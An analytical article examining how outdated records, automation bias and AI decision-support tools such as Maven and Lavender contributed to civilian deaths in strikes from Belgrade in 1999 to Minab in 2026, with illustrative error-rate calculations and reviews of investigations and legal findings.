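On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The bombs hit where the planners had aimed them. CIA director George Tenet explained the error to the House intelligence committee that July.

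The CIA had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency and had its correct street address. An officer tried to locate the address on a map by comparing building numbers on parallel streets, a land navigation method much too imprecise for aiming a bomb. It led him to the wrong building, about 300 metres from the right one.

The no-strike check failed to catch the mistake because the military and intelligence databases still listed the embassy at its former address in the old part of Belgrade, which it had left in 1996. American officials had visited the new building several times, but nobody had entered its location in the targeting databases. Tenet said that a correct entry would have exposed the mistake.

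Reviewers at several levels also missed the mistake. Tenet said their process was circular because they compared the coordinates on the target sheet with a database entry that came from the same mistaken work. One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the procurement agency, although he did not know it was an embassy. He phoned the task force with his doubts, but the strike went ahead.

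The Chinese government found this explanation unconvincing. If Tenet's account is right, the case shows why adding reviewers does not necessarily improve verification. The only person who came close to stopping the attack doubted the target because of information that was not from the target sheet. The committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor later concluded that the aircrew should not be held responsible for being given the wrong target.

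### Kunduz, 2015

In Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, the record was right but did not reach the people who needed it. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. The charity counted 42 dead. It had sent the hospital's coordinates to the American military days earlier, and the hospital was on a no-strike list.

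US Central Command published its investigation in April 2016. The crew had taken off early to help troops they believed were under attack, without the usual briefing or the no-strike list. A communications failure prevented them from receiving electronic messages in flight.

The intended target was an Afghan intelligence headquarters that the Taliban had seized, several hundred metres from the hospital. The gunship had moved further out because its crew believed someone had fired a missile at it, and its targeting system was less accurate at that distance. When the crew entered the correct coordinates, the system pointed to an empty field. They looked for a nearby building that fitted the description they had heard over the radio, and chose the hospital. When the aircraft later returned to its original orbit, the system pointed to the right building, but the crew kept to their earlier choice.

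Headquarters could still have stopped the attack. About a minute before firing, the crew sent headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to hit. Staff there had access to the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates were the hospital's.

Software is well suited to checking aiming coordinates against a no-strike list. A decision-support system that checked every set of coordinates could have raised an alarm within a second if it had received them, though somebody would still have had to act on the alarm. In Belgrade, the same software would have found nothing wrong, because the list had the embassy in another part of the city.

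The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued their revised no-strike instruction about two months after Kunduz. It requires commands to use other means, such as email or a web page, to get the list to units that aren't connected to MIDB, and warns that delay increases the risk to civilians. Neither method would have helped a crew already in the air with failed communications, who would have needed the list loaded before take-off.

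### How fast a record ages

Two disasters cannot show how often records are wrong, but a simple calculation shows how much a record's age could matter. Suppose that 1% of sites change use each year, that this rate stays constant, and that every record was correct when analysts made it. The probability that a record still holds after *t* years is then

e^(−0.01*t*)

For a seven-year-old record this is e^(−0.07), or about 93%. Of 1,000 such records, about 68 would be wrong.

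The 1% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table below gives the number of wrong records per 1,000 for three rates of change.

| Sites that change use each year | Record 1 year old | Record 7 years old | Record 20 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 34 | 95 |
| 1% | 10 | 68 | 181 |
| 5% | 49 | 295 | 632 |

The calculation also gives a maximum age for a record. In the barracks example, each premise had to be about 99.6% likely for there to be a 98% chance that all of them were true. At a 1% annual rate of change, the probability that a record of the building's function is still correct falls below 99.6% in less than five months. At 5%, this takes about four weeks.

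The real rate is unlikely to be constant. Armies that expect bombing leave their known barracks, displaced families move into empty buildings, and hospitals relocate away from the fighting. A record that stayed accurate through ten years of peace could go out of date in the first week of a war, which is when planners are most likely to use it. But a change of use does not always make a site civilian, since some of the 68 barracks might now be ammunition stores.

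Checking the site again before an attack helps only if the change is visible. If new images revealed half of the changes, planners would catch 34 of the 68 wrong records and keep the other 34. They might trust those 34 more, because each would have a recent photograph.

No published audit appears to give the share of MIDB's records that are wrong, or to break it down by age or type of site. Such an audit would not be hard to design. DIA could draw records at random and have people establish what is at each site without seeing the existing entry. If the true error rate were about 7%, a sample of 1,000 would usually measure it to within 1.6 percentage points. DIA could publish only the rate and keep the entries secret. Until it does something like this, commanders and critics have no good basis for estimating how reliable the records are.

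### Replacing the database

DIA has been building the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS) to replace the existing database, which is more than 30 years old and requires analysts to enter much of its content by hand. DIA's director expected MARS to be fully operational in 2025 (Executive Gov, 2023), but Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024) reported a delay. The article also quoted an official who expected approval within weeks for MARS to run on the Pentagon's network for secret material.

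The programme's manager said then that it was on track for early 2026 and that DIA would retire MIDB once MARS was fully operational, according to Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*. DIA does not appear to have publicly confirmed that the changeover is complete, so it is unsafe to assume that every American targeting system now uses MARS.

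MARS could make corrections faster. Its software might also compare old entries with new images and reports and flag mismatches for an analyst. But the director described a system that "takes everything that's in MIDB" and adds modern tools. That would include MIDB's mistakes, because moving a record into a new database does not verify it. If DIA wants users to see how old the evidence is, MARS will have to store the date a site was last observed separately from the date its entry was last edited. Otherwise, a seven-year-old observation could get a new date just because its record was moved.

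## Why was the school in Minab struck?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. An old American record still listed the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, although it had been a school for about ten years.

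People approved the strike, and officers chose the coordinates the missiles flew to, so this was not an autonomous weapon picking its own target. Staff prepared the target list with help from the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system. People who have looked into the strike disagree about how much Maven's AI contributed to the error.

Much of the public account comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not released its inquiry. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account and draws on interviews with officials directly involved in the inquiry. CNN has also relied on unnamed sources. Readers cannot tell whether Bloomberg and CNN spoke to some of the same people, so where their reports agree, the agreement may be weaker confirmation than it appears.

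### A base that became a school

The school stands on the border of the Guard compound, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the building had been part of the base more than a decade earlier, but had a new use and a wall around it by 2016. Bloomberg's reporters date the end of the building work slightly later, with commercial satellite images showing walls and separate entrances that appear to have been complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

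Whichever date is used, the record was about nine or ten years out of date when the missiles hit. The school's case is like the earlier example of the barracks that became a clinic, except that anyone with a recent image of the school could have seen the change.

US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, conducted the attack. Its officers created the target coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to two people briefed on the preliminary findings who spoke to CNN (KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*).

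The missiles seem to have hit where they were aimed. Experts commissioned by the UN concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound, according to Dawn's *Minab school strike violated humanitarian law*. This suggests that the planners treated the school as one more building on the base.

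### A remark in the wrong system

At least one American analyst noticed changes to the site and logged remarks about them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, as Bloomberg first reported in June. The Decoder describes that system as a digital intelligence tool. Planners who relied on the main database would not have seen the remarks.

The officials describe remarks about modifications to the site, but they do not say that the remarks identified it as a school. New walls and entrances would still have been a good reason to re-examine the site. The classification did not change in the seven years between the remarks and the strike.

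### How Maven put the site on the list

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's computer vision programme. According to the Los Angeles Times, it combines more than 150 data inputs, and commanders and their staff use it for work ranging from targeting to directing an operation. The Pentagon rapidly expanded the system's use in the year before the strike.

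In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Officials involved in the inquiry said planners wanted targets that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list. Staff entered the Minab site, still classified as a Guard facility, into Maven with other possible targets. The site came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

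The recommendation was reasonable if the classification was true, because someone who wants to disable the Guard's navy should rank its facilities highly. But the high ranking was not new evidence that the site was still a naval facility. It was based on the old classification, though it may have looked like the result of an assessment.

The original intelligence also passed through Maven before the reviews by lawyers and commanders. Reviewers who relied only on the information in Maven would have been checking a mistake against a copy of itself, as the reviewers in Belgrade did. The officials have not said exactly what each reviewer looked at.

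In past conflicts, staff spent hours preparing a target list, including assessing how each target served the operation's objectives. Before this attack, they did much of that work in minutes. American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials said the urgency of the compressed schedule contributed to the error.

A rough calculation suggests that analysts still had time to check the targets. If comparing a target record with a recent image takes ten minutes, 1,000 targets take about 167 hours, which 21 analysts could complete in one eight-hour shift. Ten minutes is an assumption, and many sites would need longer, but the school's football pitch and painted walls would probably have made it quicker to identify. The United States also chose the day the war began, so it could probably have waited another day unless it had evidence that waiting would be dangerous.

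### The team that did not review the site

After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Biden administration built up civilian-harm mitigation teams at the Pentagon. The teams mapped schools and other civilian sites around possible targets, assessed who might be present and suggested ways to strike that were less dangerous to civilians.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge told the reporters that he cut staff across several of them by about 90%, to fewer than 20, and that Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from the teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a separate decision to keep the group out of planning and operations, so more staff alone might not have changed anything.

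These reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. Even a review might have missed the error. A reviewer who began with the record would have read "Guard facility", but one who mapped the surroundings from recent images would have had a good chance of finding the school. One person could not have done this mapping properly for 1,000 targets.

### Did commanders see a warning?

On 7 July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about the age of their intelligence. Three sources said the commanders had received messages that the information behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform.

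Cohen's later CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, repeats the claim. Two sources said commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

In Bloomberg's account, by contrast, officials said some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It is not clear why they expected this.

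Both accounts can be true. CNN's sources described senior commanders and warnings in databases, while Bloomberg's described staff and what they thought Maven would do. A commander could have dismissed a general warning about old intelligence while a more junior member of staff took the absence of an alert in Maven to mean that a particular record was sound. The commander might even have felt safer ignoring the warning because staff were using Maven, though this is speculation, since nobody has reported it.

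The accounts would be harder to reconcile if Maven had shown the warnings to the same staff who were waiting for it to raise an alert, but none of the reporting establishes that the target-development platform was Maven. It also matters, and remains unclear, whether there was a warning about the Minab record in particular or only about the list as a whole.

A general warning is easy to ignore because most of the records it covers may be right. If 1% of sites change use each year, as assumed earlier for illustration, about 68 of 1,000 seven-year-old records would be wrong. A warning attached to all 1,000 would be a false alarm more than nine times in ten, and busy staff might well learn to click past it. But a commander who approved all 1,000 would be accepting dozens of targets whose use had changed, without knowing which ones.

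The two accounts also suggest different remedies. If commanders ignored warnings, the Pentagon needs a rule that keeps a target from advancing until someone resolves the warning. If staff waited for alerts that Maven was never designed to give, the Pentagon needs to teach them what the software checks. On the present evidence, it should do both.

### How far was AI responsible?

Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven. A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the error. A Pentagon spokesperson said the incident remained under investigation and declined to comment further.

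Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts supported part of the company's position, saying that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind targets, according to a person familiar with the work. This suggests that the earlier version did not re-review this intelligence, although it does not show that Palantir had promised it would.

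Reporting on the specific AI tools is less consistent. According to earlier reports cited in The Decoder, Maven included Claude, Anthropic's language model, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But the Asser Institute cites New York Times reporting that staff did not necessarily use Maven's Claude tools for this strike. According to Amnesty International, Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed on 11 March that American forces were using advanced AI to process large amounts of data for the operations. His statement establishes that American forces used AI during the war, but not that AI had any part in selecting the school.

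The school was wrongly classified as a naval base before Maven had a role in the war, so the error did not originate with AI. People can make this sort of mistake without AI, as the embassy bombing in Belgrade shows. More plausibly, the software let staff assemble a long list of targets faster than they could check it, and some of them thought the software was doing the checking. If so, AI made an old error more likely to reach the launch crews. Determining how much more likely would require the inquiry's evidence, including a record of who opened the Minab file and what they saw.

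### How many people died?

There is no final death toll. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The UN investigators also put the toll at over 150, including about 120 children, in a statement quoted in Daily Sabah's *UN investigators find evidence of likely US war crimes in Iran* (2026).

In the newsletter article *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, Shalev (2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156. The categories the prosecutor listed (120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician) add up to 155. Shalev also gives an independent count of 157, including 123 children.

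Other totals are higher. UN human rights experts cited at least 168 deaths in a July letter published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2026). Iranian state media also used the number 168, but news organisations have reported it differently. Gulf News gives it as the total, whereas Cohen gives 168 children and 14 adults, which would make 182. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reports that Iranian authorities told the New York Times at least 175 people had died. The prosecutor's breakdown and the independent count are within two of each other and are probably the better guide.

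### What the UN investigators and lawyers concluded

In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The mission's three experts answer to the UN Human Rights Council. National or international prosecutors can use its findings, but the mission is not a court.

The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the council that its wider report on Iran drew on satellite images, video, 75 documents from the Iranian government and interviews with 73 witnesses, according to a transcript in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). Iran did not let the investigators into the country. They wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to Shalev. Their evidence is therefore probably stronger on the building than on what American officers knew.

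The UN mission found that the building was clearly identifiable as a school and found no evidence of military use, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report published by CNA. The mission called the strike an indiscriminate attack and concluded that the United States' failure to update its databases and confirm the target went beyond negligence. In its view, the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. It reached a similar conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports centre in Lamerd, but Centcom has denied responsibility for that strike.

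The legal argument depends mainly on the difference between negligence and recklessness. A negligent officer fails to notice a risk that a careful one would have seen, while a reckless officer knows about the risk and goes ahead. A state can breach its duty to verify through negligence, but Human Rights Watch explains that a serious violation is a war crime only if the individuals responsible acted deliberately or recklessly.

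CNN's report therefore matters a great deal to the legal case. If commanders read that their intelligence was years old and approved the targets anyway, they knew of a risk, although a court would still have to decide whether a general warning made them aware of a *substantial* risk at this site. Bloomberg's account could help some of the staff, because someone who honestly believed that Maven would flag a stale record may have been careless without being reckless. The mission attributed recklessness to the United States as a whole, which leaves open which person, if any, had the necessary knowledge.

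The mission's reasoning did not fully persuade the lawyer Gabor Rona. According to the summary of his *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), the mission "could have said more to make a convincing case".

The case for a breach of the duty to verify is easier to make. In March, months before the mission reported, Human Rights Watch's Washington director, Sarah Yager, said the preliminary American findings showed a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". She argued that the military had clearly failed to take all feasible precautions. The organisation based its case on customary law, which binds the United States. According to a commentary in the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, commanders also remain responsible for assessing how reliable their intelligence is. On that view, Centcom's commanders could not leave that assessment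 entirely to the Defense Intelligence Agency.

A commentary in Just Security relies partly on the presumption that schools are civilian, and argues that a working primary school is not a doubtful case. That is true of the building, but the presumption applies only when there is doubt, and the planners may have had none because they apparently didn't know the school was there. The commentary also notes that an officer who believed the site was an unoccupied military facility might have found the expected civilian harm acceptable. The duty to verify is therefore the stronger basis for criticism.

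### The American response and the unreleased report

The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's findings. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said that only the Iranian regime had committed war crimes in the conflict, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, according to Gulf News. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians". None of these replies explains why the school was on the target list, since an army that intends to attack only military targets can still fail to check what its targets are.

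President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. According to Cohen, Trump also suggested, without offering evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be "AI generated". Officials involved in the inquiry said some Pentagon personnel had known within hours that the United States was responsible.

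The military completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week, and they indicated that American forces had hit the school. In the third stage, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant images and intelligence, but nobody had ordered this review by early July. CNN's sources said Centcom had also restricted access to interviews that might have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes while the strikes continued. A US official disputed the criticism, saying that an independent inquiry had to replace the third stage because the agencies involved in the strike should not investigate it. This is a good reason to keep those agencies out of the inquiry, but it doesn't justify withholding urgent lessons from people who are still choosing targets.

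The investigating officer, a general from outside Centcom, submitted findings in April. The US official said Centcom needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg report, carried by The Straits Times, described plans by Hegseth's advisers to delay publication until after the US congressional elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said then that the investigation was continuing. The elections took place on 3 November, and the report still does not appear to be public.

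The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft also sought the release of this and other civilian-harm investigations. Negotiators were still working on a final bill in mid-October, so neither provision was binding yet. The House deadline is weak because the 30 days would not begin while officials describe the investigation as unfinished. The House provision also doesn't guarantee that the public will see the report.

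### Where the checks failed

The table below lists the checks in roughly the order in which they could have stopped the strike. Some of the explanations are uncertain, for the reasons given above.

| Check | What it could have caught | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the target record | The change from base to school, visible by 2017 or 2018 | Nobody corrected the classification |
| The analyst's remarks in 2019 | Changes to the site that called for another look | The system had no connection to the main database |
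| No-strike list | A protected school at the target's coordinates | Unknown; a search for school codes would have missed a site still coded as military |
| Warnings about old intelligence | The need to check the record again | Commanders bypassed them for "expediency", according to sources cited in Cohen |
| Maven | Stale or inconsistent information, if it had a function for this | Some staff expected an alert; Palantir says finding such faults was not its responsibility |
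| Civilian-harm review | The school and the likely presence of children | The team had lost most of its staff and had no part in the planning |
| Recent satellite image | Painted walls, a football pitch and separate entrances | Planners used outdated imagery, according to The Straits Times |
| Commander's approval | The lack of any recent check on the site's function | Commanders approved targets quickly and relied on old intelligence |
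| Launch crew | An error in entering the coordinates | The coordinates matched the intended building, which was too far away for the crew to see |

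## How reliable are judgements that a person is a fighter?

The school in Minab had painted walls and a football pitch, so one recent photograph might have corrected its record. But a photograph rarely settles whether a person is a fighter, because members of armed groups often wear ordinary clothes and live at home. Armies therefore infer membership from behaviour, sometimes with the help of decision-support software.

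### From phone records to a score

Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a technique called positive-unlabelled learning, which an army can use when it has a list of known fighters and phone records for the whole population. Engineers give the software the known fighters as examples and leave everyone else unlabelled. The software finds characteristics common among the examples and scores everyone else by how closely they resemble the known fighters. Officers then choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a suspect.

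In a February 2023 presentation about a tool of this kind, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, said the military had first used it in Gaza in 2021. A book by the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, lists behaviour that could raise a person's score, such as belonging to a chat group with a known militant or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. These may be useful clues in peacetime, but in a war, families who flee the bombing also change addresses and lose or swap phones. Civilians' records then start to look more like fighters' records, which is a form of distribution shift.

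The unlabelled people are not all civilians, because some are fighters the army hasn't found. What the software learns is who resembles the people on the list. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto, two computer scientists, showed in 2008 how to turn this into a probability that someone is a fighter, provided that the known fighters are a random sample of all fighters:

P(fighter) = P(on the list) / *c*

Here *c* is the share of all fighters who are already on the list. If people with a certain pattern of behaviour have a 30% chance of being on the list, and the list covers half of all fighters, such a person has a 60% chance of being a fighter. If the list covers three-quarters of fighters, the chance is 40%. An army can't know *c* without knowing how many fighters it has missed. The fighters on the list are also unlikely to be a random sample, since senior or careless ones are easier to find.

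The system's judgement that a person is a fighter is a statistical guess, but the database stores it beside facts such as a name and a date of birth. If the entry shows only "suspected operative", a later user can't see how weak the evidence was.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces the best-known account of such a system, a 2024 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said a system called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the officers' claims. People approved the strikes, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon system.

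According to the officers, about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and judged 90% of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer, whom +972 calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to make sure the target was a man. The army assumed that the groups' military wings had no women, so a woman's voice meant that the machine had made a mistake.

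This review could not detect when a man was a civilian, but at 20 seconds per name, six people could review 37,000 names in less than a working week. At an hour per name, 100 people would need about 46 eight-hour days. Another officer defended the trade-off, saying that in war it was not worth spending time on junior militants and that he was willing to accept the errors.

The 10% error rate is less informative than it looks, mainly because of what the staff were checking. +972 describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", a broader category than membership of its military wing, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of operatives included civil defence workers. Sample size was a smaller problem, because if the sample contained 300 people, chance alone would usually move the result by no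 more than 3.4 percentage points.

B. said that officers lowered the score threshold for attacking someone on days without enough targets, and that Lavender marked police and civil defence staff when the army defined operatives more broadly. An accuracy rate measured at one threshold does not hold at a lower one.

It is unclear how many of the 37,000 the army attacked, and sources gave accounts of the timing that are hard to reconcile. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two, but others said the army didn't approve the sweeping use of Lavender until about two weeks into the war.

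B. also defended the software, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right that grieving people make worse judgements, but testing this would require the error rate of officers doing the same job without Lavender, and nobody appears to have published one.

### What the Israeli military says

The Israel Defense Forces told the Guardian in 2024 that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to be attacked. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. It also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one.

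Some of this is compatible with the officers' account, because the military described what its directives required, while the officers described what they did. But the military's denial that it used AI for prediction is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, which described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes that this tool was either Lavender or another one built on the same technology. Even if it was a different tool, the denial would be accurate only if the military had stopped using it.

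New testimony appeared in September 2026 in the documentary *NAZA*, for which Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Yuval Abraham had also reported the 2024 investigation. According to The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*, one interviewee put Lavender's error rate at 15% and said it had linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. If that error rate applies to the phone numbers, 9,000 to 10,500 of them would be wrong. The total of 60,000 to 70,000 doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier figure of 37,000, because one person can have several numbers.

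The newspaper criticised the film for rarely explaining how close each speaker was to the events and for offering no independent verification. Abraham replied that Guardian editors had seen the raw material and that the filmmakers had verified the soldiers' identities and the cases they discussed, according to The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026), but readers cannot check either claim.

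On 1 October the military said that Lavender "assists intelligence analysts" and that AI had never independently selected targets (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*). The military also says that a person's inclusion in the database can't be the only basis for treating them as a target. Both sides therefore now agree that Lavender exists and that the military uses it to help identify suspected operatives, but they disagree about how much further evidence officers needed before an attack.

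Academic work has not settled how reliable these judgements are. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, find the reported design technically plausible and conclude that the military's use of it gravely violated international law. But their account of how officers used Lavender relies heavily on Abraham's reporting, so it does not independently corroborate that reporting. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* said in 2024 that outsiders could not fully judge the claims without access to the systems, and that is still true.

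### The wrong phone or the wrong house

Even a correct judgement that a man is a fighter does not establish where he is. +972's sources said the military used several tracking programmes, including one called Where's Daddy?, to alert officers when a marked person entered his family home, and that an officer then marked the house for bombing. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military was using a tool with this function, but did not confirm its other technical details.

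A tool like this works only if the phone belongs to the right man, its location is accurate, and he still has it with him when the bomb arrives. Human Rights Watch argues that neither phone-mast data nor a phone's GPS is accurate enough on its own for such an attack. B. said that militants sometimes gave their phones to a son, an older brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home with his family. He said most of Lavender's mistakes were of this kind.

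The man may also have gone out. In GreatReporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), a soldier recalls the bombing of a flat after the father had left without his phone. The soldier said the father's two young daughters were at home and both died. Another interviewee in the film said strikes aimed at several Hamas company commanders killed their families while the commanders were out fighting. The Times of Israel notes that the film gives no date for those strikes.

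Suppose there is a 90% chance that a man marked as a target is a fighter, a 90% chance that the phone is his, and a 90% chance that he is at home when the bomb lands. If these chances are independent, there is only a 73% chance that all three are true. Staff who check a sample of names against intelligence files may measure only how often the men are fighters.

A second source of information just before the attack would help. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) says the tracking method used children's words to confirm that their fathers were at home. Such speech is better evidence of the father's presence than a phone signal alone, but it also means the listeners knew a child was probably there.

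Two of +972's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. The military denies that its directives ever automatically approved a fixed number of civilian deaths. Under either account, if the targeted man is not a fighter or is not there, the strike kills the family without the expected military gain.

### Why a small error rate can produce many wrong names

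The base-rate problem described earlier for rocket launchers is worse for people, because an army may search an entire population. Suppose, for illustration, that software examines 1,000,000 adults, 3% of whom are fighters, and that it finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

There are 30,000 fighters, and the software flags 27,000 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 970,000 people, or 9,700. It therefore flags 36,700 people, of whom 26% are not fighters. An engineer could still truthfully tell a commander that the software clears 99% of civilians.

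The total happens to be close to the 37,000 reported for Lavender, but the inputs are invented and can't be used to estimate Lavender's error rate. A 10% error rate is possible in principle. To achieve it while finding the same number of fighters, the software could wrongly flag only 3,000 other people, or about one in 320.

The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are not fighters |
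|---|---|---|---|
| 3% are fighters | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
| 1% are fighters | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| 3% are fighters, lower threshold | 28,500 | 29,100 | 51% |
| 3% are fighters, faulty labels | 27,000 | 19,500 | 42% |

The second row could describe a district that most fighters have left. There are fewer fighters for the software to find, but it is no worse at recognising who is a fighter.

In the third row, officers lower the threshold to get more targets. The software now finds 95% of the fighters but wrongly flags 3% of everyone else. This adds 20,900 people to the list, and only 1,500 of them are fighters. A sample drawn from the original list would not have revealed how few of the added people are fighters.

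For the last row, suppose that the engineers labelled some police and civil defence workers as fighters in the training data. The software now flags half of the 20,000 non-fighters with similar jobs, and 1% of the other 950,000. If the people checking the list use the same loose definition, they will count those 10,000 workers as correctly flagged and report an error rate of about 20%, when the true rate is 42%.

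### Kabul, August 2021

People can make the same kind of mistake without scoring software. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the courtyard of a house. The strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

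The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and presented his findings that November. Intelligence had warned of another attack involving a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. The strike team saw one at a place they associated with Islamic State's Afghan branch and followed it for about eight hours. They interpreted the driver's stops and the things he carried in light of the warning. They saw someone hand over a computer bag, which seemed significant because the airport bomber had used a similar bag. Said found that this one was just a computer bag. The team never found the Corolla that the intelligence was about.

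Said blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time. He called the strike an honest mistake and found no violation of the law of war. He recommended that strike teams include someone whose job is to challenge the others' conclusions.

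The team in Kabul spent eight hours on one man, more than a thousand times as long as B. says he spent on each of Lavender's targets. They still mistook him for a fighter, because each ordinary thing he did seemed to confirm their first suspicion. So more time helps only if reviewers use it to look for evidence that the person is a civilian. In Kabul, someone could have tried to find out who owned the car and where the man worked.

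### Why the true error rate stays unknown

The Pentagon defended the Kabul strike for nearly three weeks before admitting that Ahmadi was not a threat. It might not have admitted this if journalists had not visited the house, spoken to his relatives and colleagues, and obtained security-camera footage of him filling water containers at his workplace. Few deaths in air strikes are investigated this closely, and outside reporters can't always reach the site.

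Even with access, it can be hard to establish whether a person is a fighter. Armed groups seldom publish membership lists, relatives may be afraid to tell the truth, and a man may have left the group years ago. People also disagree about who counts as a fighter, so two honest investigators with the same facts could give different answers. One of +972's sources asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who used to belong to it, counts as an operative.

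Militaries rarely collect the evidence needed to tell how reliable these judgements are. Emily Tripp, director of Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, says in Arab News' *Can an Israeli film change the debate* that assessments after a strike generally cover whether it hit the intended target, not how many civilians died. Such an assessment could record a strike on a house as a success even if the man inside was a teacher rather than a fighter. The Israeli military says it examines unintended civilian harm and has reviewed hundreds of incidents, but it has not published an error rate for Lavender from these reviews.

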